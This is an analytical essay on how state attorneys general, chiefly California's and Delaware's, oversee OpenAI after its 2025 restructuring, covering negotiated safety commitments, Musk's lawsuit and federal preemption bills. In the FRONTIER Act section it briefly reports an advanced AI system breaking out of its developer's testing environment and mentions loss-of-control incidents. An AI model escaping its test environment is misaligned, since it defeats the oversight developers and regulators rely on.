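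The public did not necessarily learn the answers, though. Bonta's office would not tell The Markup whether OpenAI had replied to its letter, because the office does not comment on open investigations. An attorney general can use confidential facts to negotiate better terms, but outsiders then have to trust that the office asked the right questions.

### Why a company would agree

A company that is trying to close a deal or list its shares has a strong reason to settle, as OpenAI did in 2025. But the pending deal or listing also limits what the company will give up. Not For Private Gain expressed disappointment that the final terms did not give the nonprofit control of artificial general intelligence once OpenAI builds it, but acknowledged that such control would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of going public.

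Bad publicity can change a company's behavior even without a deal. In 2015, New York's attorney general and the Federal Communications Commission criticized PayPal for planning to make customers accept automated calls. PayPal backed down within weeks. The commission's enforcement chief, Travis LeBlanc, told Citron that the company had gone further than the law required in order to protect its reputation.

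A company also cannot count on one political party to protect it. Most of the offices that led on privacy had Democratic attorneys general, but Citron included Republican offices too, such as Texas and Indiana. Attorneys general from both parties have acted on AI as well. Bonta and Jennings are Democrats, while Republican attorneys general sued OpenAI in Florida, subpoenaed it in Alabama and organized the multistate letter from Iowa. They may want quite different things from OpenAI, but it would still have to deal with all of them.

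A company's signed promise can make a later case against it easier to prove. Many states use an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company agrees to change its conduct and often to pay a fine. Under most of these assurances, breaking the promise counts as initial proof that the company broke the law.

### From one company to the rest

Companies that operate nationally often follow the strictest state's rules everywhere because it is cheaper than offering fifty versions of a product. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect". Dishman similarly describes the Federal Trade Commission's settlements as becoming "de facto regulations" because their reforms shape corporate practice nationwide.

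As California's attorney general, Kamala Harris used the state's influence to get mobile apps to post privacy policies. In 2011, nearly three-quarters of the most downloaded apps had none. In February 2012, Harris persuaded six companies whose platforms covered most of the market, including Apple and Google, to show users an app's policy before installation. Facebook joined the agreement in June. She also sent warning letters to 100 companies whose apps had no policy, threatening penalties of $2,500 for every download by a Californian. When she asked United Airlines on Twitter where its policy was, the airline posted one within a day. She sued Delta after it did not answer its warning letter.

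This is one of Citron's best examples, but it is not a pure case of acting under old law. The warning letters relied on a 2003 California statute that specifically required privacy policies. Bill Lockyer, one of Harris's predecessors, had proposed that statute. Citron concluded that attorneys general shaped privacy most effectively when they combined several tools, including legislation.

The California effect could be even stronger for AI. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a safeguard that it trains into the model for California would normally protect users in Ohio too, as would a promise to test the model before release. But many of OpenAI's 2025 commitments concern the foundation's powers and its Class N shares, and a company that isn't controlled by a charity could not copy those.

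### What the petitioners asked for

Two groups wrote to the attorneys general in April 2025, while OpenAI still planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. Both wanted to stop the plan, but they disagreed about what should happen next.

About 60 leaders of nonprofits, unions and foundations signed the first appeal, which went to Bonta alone. Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues (2025), in *Petition for Attorney General Action*, wanted him to sue OpenAI and move its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. Their argument was based on charitable trust law:

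1. OpenAI's founding certificate dedicated its property "irrevocably" to charitable purposes, so everything the nonprofit owned or developed belonged in a charitable trust.
2. In 2019 the nonprofit moved its staff and technology into a for-profit arm. This was acceptable only because the nonprofit's board controlled that arm.
3. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, but he was soon back in charge. The petitioners blamed people with a financial interest in the company and concluded that the board no longer had real control.
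4. The new plan would end even the board's formal control, which would complete the diversion of charitable property to private investors.

They also argued that OpenAI was violating its federal tax exemption by enriching private investors. They wanted a court to block the restructuring and value the charitable assets at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount a group led by Musk had offered for them.

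Their model was California's treatment of nonprofit health insurers and hospitals in the 1990s. After moving assets to a for-profit subsidiary, Blue Cross of California gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to The Markup.

The second appeal was the Not for Private Gain letter to both Bonta and Jennings. More than 30 experts signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees, according to Goldman (2025) in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. The signers wanted the nonprofit to keep control and thought no amount of money could make up for losing it. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

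In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not for Private Gain applied this duty to OpenAI's directors, arguing that giving up control of a leading developer would threaten OpenAI's mission so clearly that the board had no legal power to do it. This theory suited Bonta and Jennings because they could use it to object to the loss of control without first proving that the price was unfair.

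When OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control, it credited "constructive dialogue" with the two offices, in a statement Lawfare quoted. Not For Private Gain wrote again a week later to warn that "control" might mean little, and that the attorneys general would lose any power the nonprofit's board lost. The group wanted the new company's certificate to put the mission above profit in every decision. It also wanted the nonprofit to be able to fire the company's executives, or equally strong outside enforcement.

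### OpenAI's reply

In its 15 May letter to Bonta, OpenAI answered only the April petition. It mainly argued that the petitioners were attacking a plan that no longer existed. Because the nonprofit would keep control, OpenAI said, there was no "conversion" to block and no sale that required a price. It dismissed Musk's offer as a competitor's sham.

The company also denied diverting any charitable property. It wrote that in 2019 the nonprofit had exchanged its assets for a stake in the for-profit arm, at a fair value set by an independent appraisal, and still held that stake. It added that the 1990s health cases relied on a California statute about health facilities, which did not apply to an AI company. It also pointed out that Bonta's own office had recently called such tax questions a matter for the Internal Revenue Service.

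OpenAI was right that much of the petition no longer applied after it changed its plan, and its answer on the health cases is convincing. It was less persuasive about November 2023. OpenAI attributed Altman's return to support from nearly all its employees and noted that it had since added five independent directors. But the petitioners' complaint was that the board could not enforce its most important decision, and the employees' support for Altman does not seem to answer that.

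Bonta settled without suing, so his review produced no ruling on either side's theory. The petitioners did not get the assets moved. The foundation's $130 billion stake was well above their minimum, but OpenAI's total value had also risen from $300 billion to about $500 billion.

The final terms included more of what Not For Private Gain had called for, although they put the mission first only in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain still described the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's mission, but called the result "a substantial improvement" and listed 20 concessions. It also said that the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, because they would hold regular meetings and could check whether the company kept specific promises.

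### How far the comparison with privacy holds

The closest privacy precedent for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is probably Google's 2013 agreement with 38 states and the District of Columbia. The company's Street View cars had collected data from people's unsecured wireless networks, possibly including parts of emails. Google promised to put an employee in charge of a privacy program, train its staff and set procedures for future incidents. Citron saw the agreement as part of a pattern in which attorneys general turned voluntary corporate practices into legal duties. They have also required technical safeguards. Uber, for example, agreed with New York in 2016 to encrypt riders' location data.

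These promises cost companies little compared with what AI safety may require. Google paid $7 million, and a company that encrypts data can still sell its product. Halting the release of a frontier model could cost far more, so a company has much more reason to resist or to interpret its promise narrowly.

Privacy promises were also easier to check. Anyone could see whether an app had a privacy policy, but experts disagree about whether a given test shows that an AI model is safe. The states could borrow data security standards from the Federal Trade Commission, which a former Maryland official described to Citron as the "mother ship" because of its technical knowledge. AI safety has no equally settled standards.

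Citron's evidence also comes largely from the offices she was studying, which had good reason to remember their successes, though she did criticize them for relying too much on weak informal agreements. Their work also did not solve the wider problem. In *Data Defenders*, an article about how attorneys general protect privacy, Frazier (2025) still lamented the country's long failure to stop data brokers from selling sensitive information.

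### What would have to be true

For this view to hold for AI companies, an attorney general needs leverage that lasts after a deal closes. OpenAI wanted permission to restructure and now has it. It will presumably want approval for other deals, but until then the main pressure on it is the threat of a lawsuit, which works only if the company thinks it could lose.

The office also has to learn about a broken promise in time to act. OpenAI's staff will usually know about a failed safety test long before Bonta does, and a quarterly meeting may come after the model is public.

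The foundation's directors must be willing to use their powers as well. The Safety and Security Committee's right to stop a dangerous model protects nobody if the committee never uses it. To win a lawsuit over that failure, Bonta would have to prove that the directors ignored the mission rather than made a difficult judgment that turned out badly.

Finally, the commitments have to spread to other companies. If OpenAI holds back a dangerous model and a competitor releases a similar one a month later, OpenAI has delayed the public's exposure to the danger by only a month.

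## The view that negotiated commitments are too weak to count as oversight

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, thinks the two attorneys general preserved an arrangement that had already failed. On the day the deal closed, he argued in Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* that OpenAI's nonprofit served "at the beck and call" of the company it was supposed to control. He had made a similar complaint in May 2025, when OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. He said in a Public Citizen statement that keeping the status quo was no victory, because OpenAI had led the industry in putting safety second under that arrangement.

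Other critics accept that the final terms were better than OpenAI's original plan, but doubt that those terms would restrain a company that did not want to comply.

### Critics and supporters of the deal

Much of the criticism is about who will use the foundation's powers, because all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the Safety and Security Committee needed more independence to work well. Orson Aguilar, who helped write the April 2025 petition to Bonta, saw no meaningful change in the company's influence over the nonprofit.

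Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was less pessimistic. He told CalMatters that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, but that its value would depend on who sat on it and how active they were.

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement but also worried about the committee. It wanted the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors alone could not oversee a company with thousands of employees. It also found that the foundation has a financial reason to hurry. The foundation's warrant for extra shares pays out only if OpenAI Group's share price rises far enough before the deadline, so delaying a model could cost the foundation a lot of money. Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, and the foundation is a stockholder.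 But a director could argue that more money for the foundation's grants serves the mission.

Nonprofit control could even make the company less accountable. Shareholders in an ordinary company can replace directors who perform badly, and Public Citizen objected that OpenAI's structure would shield the business from that pressure. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's right to appoint them mostly protects them from big investors such as Microsoft. It cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. This objection is stronger when the structure is judged as corporate governance than as a safety measure, because shareholders with more power over the board would probably push for faster releases.

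Jennings defended the deal in the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement. She said that after "a long and intensive negotiation" OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Jennings and Weissman could both be right, because she was describing the rules and Weissman was describing how the nonprofit had behaved.

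### How well the wording holds up

Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Safety and Security Committee a right to approve OpenAI's safety decisions, "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization. Outsiders do not know what that practice was. If the committee had reviewed only major launches, OpenAI could argue that it does not have to submit smaller ones. If Weissman is right that the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business, current practice may have been to approve everything. Nobody has to publish the contract that contains the approval right.

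A state lawyer could answer with paragraph 11, which does not mention past practice and confirms that the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. But neither paragraph requires the committee to use its power, or even to record why it allowed a release. Not For Private Gain calls for the attorneys general to require the committee to record important safety decisions in writing as it makes them. Without such records, it would be hard to prove in court that the committee had considered anything other than the mission.

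The promise to protect teenagers sets no standard, but this may matter less than it seems, because Bonta can still sue under consumer-protection law if ChatGPT harms children. Paragraphs 23 and 28 preserve his right to do so.

Under paragraph 18, OpenAI Group's executives must be "available to meet" with the attorney general's office every quarter. If the office does not ask for a meeting, OpenAI can hold none without breaking the agreement. Not For Private Gain expected the schedule to make active oversight routine, but the wording does not guarantee that. The schedule is more useful to an office that does ask, because OpenAI must then help set an agenda and provide timely information, and the office can call extra meetings as needed.

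If the foundation's board gave up the Class N shares, the foundation would lose its right to appoint directors and its six approval rights over corporate changes. The memorandum does not make the committee's powers conditional on those shares, so the powers would formally survive, but the foundation would then depend on a contract with a company it no longer controlled.

The main protection is paragraph 5, which requires the foundation's directors to act in support of the mission. An attorney general would have a strong case against a board that gave up control for nothing, but a much weaker one against a board that sold control for $100 billion and planned to spend the money on AI safety grants.

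The lack of a fixed penalty is a more serious problem. If OpenAI broke a promise, the state would have to sue in San Francisco and win an order telling the company to do what it had already agreed to. The judge could punish OpenAI for contempt only if it disobeyed that order. If a judge had entered the settlement as a court order, the state could have asked for a contempt ruling right away. As it is, OpenAI could break a promise, expect to lose in court and still gain enough time to release a model, unless the state won an emergency order.

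There are some good replies to this view. OpenAI has consented to the San Francisco court's jurisdiction, so it cannot spend months disputing where the case belongs, and it cannot end the memorandum on its own. A fixed fine might also have been too small to matter to a company worth about $500 billion. If a broken promise misled the public, the state could also seek civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

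Only the attorney general and the foundation are parties to the memorandum. OpenAI filed OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation the day after the signing. Many of the memorandum's promises are about what OpenAI Group will do, and to enforce them, the state might have to ask a judge to make the foundation use its control over the company.

Several shorter terms are also looser than they first appear:

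| Subject | California's wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Both stay in California, subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law | The boards could decide that their duties require a move |
| OpenAI Charter | OpenAI Group "will publish" it as the principles it will use | How far the company must follow it in a particular case |
| Second separate director | At least one "current" foundation director will serve only on the foundation's board | OpenAI need not recruit anyone with safety expertise |
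| Training on directors' duties | OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it | The company helps to train the people who supervise it |
| Annual report | Must "demonstrate its progress toward its mission" | Whether the company has to report failures |
| Other assurances | The memorandum contains all the terms | Bonta cannot enforce a promise that OpenAI made only in a meeting |

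### Dependence on one official

Better drafting would not help if nobody enforced the terms, and in California the attorney general decides whether to enforce them. A future attorney general might care less about AI, have too little money for a long case, or worry that OpenAI would move jobs to another state. Because the meetings are private, the public might never learn that the office had not acted on a breach.

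OpenAI cannot end the memorandum alone, because both sides must agree. But a friendly attorney general could release the company from every promise in it by signing a letter. The memorandum does not require a judge's approval or a public announcement. Delaware's conditions would still apply, so OpenAI would need friendly attorneys general in both states to be free of both sets of commitments. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but his successors may not be willing to fight the company.

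Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's highest court let a charity's trustees sue as well, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to the attorney general. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounted this history in January 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

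### Musk's lawsuit as a test of private enforcement

Besides the attorney general, a charity's trustees can sue to enforce its purpose, and so can anyone with a "special interest" in the charity. If the OpenAI Foundation's directors sued, most of them would be challenging decisions they had helped to make. Members of the public generally cannot sue, even though OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, because courts want to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. Donors are the most plausible alternative to the attorney general.

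Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. If so, the gifts might have created a charitable trust that he could ask a court to enforce. In March 2025, when Rogers considered his request to block the restructuring, she wrote that if there was a trust, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", as Fortune (2025) reported. But Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting.

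OpenAI (2025) asked Rogers to reject the claim before trial. It argued that Musk had no standing because he had not made the cash donations himself. He had given the money through another charity and through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money and take the donor's advice on where to give it. The company also argued that California law did not let donors enforce a charitable trust.

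Rogers disagreed on both points. Her reasoning on donors went roughly as follows:

1. *Holt* relied on the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of trust law. The 1959 edition excluded donors from suing simply as donors.
2. The 2012 edition lists donors among those who may sue, and California courts have followed its updated rules.
3. In 2005 a California appeals court had already let a donor, the L.B. Research & Education Foundation, sue over a professorship that it said UCLA had not filled as the gift required.
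4. Musk therefore had standing both as a donor and because he had a special interest in how OpenAI used his gifts.

The donor-advised funds did not change this, because they had paid OpenAI on Musk's advice. Rogers added that the opposite rule would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached conditions to his money.

A footnote in Rogers's order could help attorneys general too. OpenAI argued that California's nonprofit statute did not apply because of the internal affairs doctrine, a doctrine it had also mentioned in its May 2025 letter to Bonta. Rogers rejected the argument because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, done most of its work, and allegedly breached its duties in California.

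At the trial in spring 2026, Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that on 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims.

The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust," Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the Daily Journal. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). DW reported that Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a factual question. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

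Judge Rogers decided in January that Musk could challenge OpenAI's conversion. The later verdict avoided deciding whether donors can challenge a nonprofit AI lab's conversion, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* concluded. Rogers's order is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, so other courts do not have to follow it, and OpenAI could still contest it if the appeal goes ahead.

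Even if other judges agree with Rogers, donors are a poor substitute for an attorney general. They must have given money for a specific purpose and must sue in time, and few can afford years of litigation against a company like OpenAI. A rich donor may also have other motives, as OpenAI said of Musk, who runs a competitor. And a donor can enforce only the terms of the gift. Musk's lawsuit could not have forced OpenAI to meet with Bonta or give him 21 days' notice, because the memorandum applies only to its parties.

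The memorandum did not block private lawsuits, and Musk's suit still went to trial. The day after the restructuring closed, his lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025).

Musk's lawsuit also made public some revealing documents that Bonta and Jennings may have seen privately during their reviews. In 2017 Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. In 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control".

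### The case for a statute, and for bargaining in the meantime

If the problem is vague promises that bind one company and depend on one official, the natural remedy is a statute that sets the same duties for every developer. For example, a legislature could require all developers to report a serious safety incident within a fixed number of days and set the fine for not reporting. The legislature would not have to wait until a company needed permission for a deal. A later attorney general could fail to enforce the law but could not cancel it by letter. Companies would also have less reason to interpret their duties narrowly, because their competitors would bear the same costs.

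Public Citizen's own proposal would make legislation more important. The group wanted OpenAI's nonprofit dissolved and its assets given to new charities. This would remove the conflicts of interest on the foundation's board, but attorneys general could no longer use charity law to supervise OpenAI's business. An attorney general worried about a dangerous model would have to rely on consumer-protection or nuisance law, unless the state had passed a better law.

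A statute would not entirely solve the problem of an attorney general who is unwilling to act, since state AI laws commonly leave enforcement to that office. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to publish safety information or by letting injured people sue. But laws take time to pass, and OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 did not depend on new legislation.

*Not For Private Gain* welcomed the attorneys general's decision to bargain. It stressed that most of the improvements were conditions that OpenAI could not ignore without risking legal action. The agreements also covered details that a general law would probably never include, such as who would chair OpenAI's safety committee.

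The group thought OpenAI's conduct under the agreements might matter more than the legal terms. It suggested several things to watch over the following year, including whether the foundation appointed a new independent director with relevant expertise and a chief executive other than Altman. It also wanted OpenAI to disclose how the warrant worked and how the company would carry out the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing and help another project.

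## The view that frontier AI should be overseen in Washington, not by the states

People who want a statute instead of negotiated promises still have to decide whether the federal government or the states should write it. In November 2025, President Donald Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI instead of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

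Several AI companies had already asked for something similar. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI rules, and complained that 781 state bills were pending. Google also asked for federal law to prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier models. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, backed a moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic also preferred a federal standard, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year moratorium too blunt, and the company endorsed California's SB 53. The companies mainly disagreed about whether states should have to stop regulating before Congress had passed rules to replace theirs.

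### The case against fifty overseers

Trump made the official case in Executive Order 14365, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". This worry is reasonable for laws on hiring or lending software, which can reach very small firms, but less convincing for frontier developers. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company that size can afford to file similar reports in several states. Its costs would rise much more if two states demanded incompatible safeguards in the same model.

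The order also objects to state laws that regulate beyond state borders. Supporters of state action see the wide reach of California's rules as an advantage, but people in other states cannot vote for California's attorney general. The law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Catherine Sharkey gave the federalism argument against such reach in *Backdoor Federalization* (2006). They argued that in a national market, a state can give its own residents the benefits of a rule while people elsewhere bear much of the cost.

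Companies may also learn what a general statute requires only after they lose a lawsuit. Meta, for example, did not know how a New Mexico court would count violations until its trial. This objection is much weaker against SB 53, which sets out developers' duties in advance. Yet the leading federal bill would displace laws like SB 53 and leave the vague older statutes in place.

Politics is another concern, because suing an unpopular AI company is good publicity for an attorney general who has to run for office. Moving oversight to Washington would not remove this problem, since the president appoints and can fire the head of the Justice Department. The order itself accuses states of embedding "ideological bias" in AI models.

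The national-security argument is harder to answer. Federal agencies have classified information about foreign hackers and weapons programs that a state office would not normally see, so an attorney general could hardly judge whether a model would help a hostile government break into a power grid. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described a "remarkable shift" in the debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyber capabilities in April 2026. The White House had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI, but it began to take them more seriously.

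### From a proposed moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 a House committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The House passed the bill, but the Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Senators had tried to save the ban by shortening it to five years and exempting some laws on child safety and deceptive practices, but the compromise failed.

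Republican lawmakers circulated new preemption language that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Trump asked Congress to put it in the annual defense bill (The Star, *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI*, 2025), but Congress passed the bill without it. Trump signed the executive order on 11 December.

### What an executive order can displace

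Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is the basis of preemption. But an executive order is an instruction to federal officials. It can override a state law only if Congress has given the president that power, and no statute gives him a general power over state AI laws. The order therefore works through other means:

1. The Justice Department had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The task force cannot cancel a law. It has to convince a judge that the law unlawfully regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is illegal for some other reason.
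2. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission can do this only within the authority Congress gave it. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out its blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because it lacked that authority.
3. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its own ban on deception preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The theory is that a company cannot obey both a state law requiring false answers and a federal law against deceiving people.
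4. The Commerce Department must deny some leftover broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Other agencies must consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no such laws or sign a binding agreement not to enforce them.

The last method could stop an attorney general from enforcing an AI law without any court finding the law invalid. But a state could challenge the condition by arguing that Congress never authorized it. In a state with an independently elected attorney general, there might also be a dispute over whether the governor could sign such an agreement.

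None of this stops an attorney general from bringing an ordinary consumer-protection suit. If the suit accuses a company of lying about its safety tests, the state is enforcing a requirement of honesty that federal law also imposes.

The Federal Trade Commission was supposed to issue its statement by March 2026. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft, which describes laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with a federal scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still called it a proposed statement in late November. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the commission it had no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would not settle whether state laws are preempted. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to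 the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its labeling rules preempted lawsuits over a drug.

The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration got a weaker state law, but it did not establish that it could preempt one. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they were probably not the only cause, because the legislature had already amended the act once.

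### The bills of 2026

In March, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The more serious proposal came on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They cited the need for greater uniformity, among other reasons, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). For three years, the act would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

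Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft paired preemption with federal requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists requirements for transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought that, as written, its preemption clause made it worse than nothing. A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The following week, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were split between compromise and much more sweeping regulation.

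Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Erin Houchin, one of its sponsors, argued for it by citing that week's news that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. She said in a statement from Trahan's office that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no attorney general has. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could be issued without advance notice in an emergency. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and a company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. These orders would be far more useful than a state lawsuit when a model might become dangerous within days.

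Attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that they could opt in to receive safety reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But if the Justice Department sued a developer, no state could file its own case over the same violations while the federal one continued, and any state case already under way would pause, even if the federal case were weaker.

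The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and their version may look quite different. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. This would set a national minimum, but companies would not get the single set of rules they had asked for. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Trump could still veto a bill that left strong state laws in place, so Jung's point that preemption needs bipartisan compromise applies to the new Congress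 too.

### Why general consumer law usually survives

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk. These are public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The section has no end date, so it is narrower than the June draft but permanent. It spares general laws that do not target AI developers, which include most of the laws attorneys general have used so far:

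| State power | Likely effect of the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety statutes, such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Mostly displaced; the sponsors' summary names all three as targets |
| Lawsuits over deceptive claims about a product | Spared |
| Public nuisance lawsuits | Spared, although some court orders might not be |
| Laws protecting minors from AI | Expressly spared |
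| Charity supervision | Probably spared; the section does not mention charities |

Lawmakers have practical reasons for this exception. A ban on enforcing general law would let a company defraud customers through a chatbot in ways that would be illegal through a call center. The ban would also lose votes, because attorneys general in both parties use these statutes and would lobby to keep them. Even Trump, in his order, told his advisers not to propose preempting child-safety laws, although the order did not bar the task force from challenging those laws in the meantime.

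The exception could still cause disputes. Suppose a state wins a consumer-protection case, and the judge orders the developer to report every future loss-of-control incident to the attorney general. The state would say the order enforces a general law. The company would reply that section 9 covers any "order, or other requirement", and that this one imposes a new reporting duty. The company's argument seems fairly strong, because the bill lists loss of control among the incidents that states could no longer make developers report. An order to pay penalties for past deception would be much less vulnerable to this challenge.

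Federal law can also preserve a state's right to sue but take away its investigative tools. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general could sue national banks under state lending law but could not demand their records with his own subpoena. That rule came from a banking statute. Section 9 contains no similar rule, though a later bill might.

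### Whether federal law could displace charity supervision

The executive order targets "State AI laws", and California's charity statute is not one, because it applies to a museum in the same way as to the OpenAI Foundation. The federal government has no real substitute for the statute. The Internal Revenue Service can revoke a charity's tax exemption and tax insiders who enrich themselves, but it does not generally sue directors to make them follow the charity's purpose.

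Congress could probably override state charity supervision of an AI developer if it did so explicitly, because the developer's business crosses state lines. Courts have often presumed that Congress does not mean to override a traditional state power, so a vague clause might not be enough. Congress would also have to decide who should protect the foundation's assets afterward. None of the main proposals from 2025 and 2026 seems to have attempted this.

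The California memorandum is a little more exposed to federal preemption than the statute behind it, because it requires OpenAI to give the state timely information about its operations. If the FRONTIER Act passed, OpenAI might argue that enforcing this promise amounted to imposing a state disclosure requirement. California could point to *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that federal airline law blocked customers' consumer-fraud claims but let them sue the airline for breaking its own promises. OpenAI would answer that its promises were closer to regulation than to an ordinary contract, because it made them to a regulator who could have tried to block its restructuring. California probably has the better argument, since OpenAI signed voluntarily and got what it wanted in return.

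### Defenses that need no new law

Companies can challenge state AI laws under the Commerce Clause without waiting for Congress to act. The clause lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts also read it as limiting how states can regulate that trade. Courts are likely to strike down a state law that favors local businesses, but much more likely to uphold one that treats all companies alike, even if companies in other states have to change their practices. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. An AI developer could argue that making a separate version of a model for one state is harder than separating pork by state, but *Ross* makes it difficult to win just by showing that a California rule has national effects.

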